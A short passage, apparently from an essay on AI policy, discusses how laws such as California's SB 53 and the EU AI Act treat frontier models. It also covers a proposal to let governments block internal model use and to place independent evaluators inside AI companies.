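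Some existing laws may widen the gap between what a company's staff can use and what the public can use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model publicly, and the European Union's AI Act sets conditions for selling one in the EU. Amodei's proposed legislation would also let the government block a model's training or internal use. That would answer much of the essay's objection, but a government would need to know which models a company was running internally and what it was using them for. To provide that information, Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to place independent evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some.
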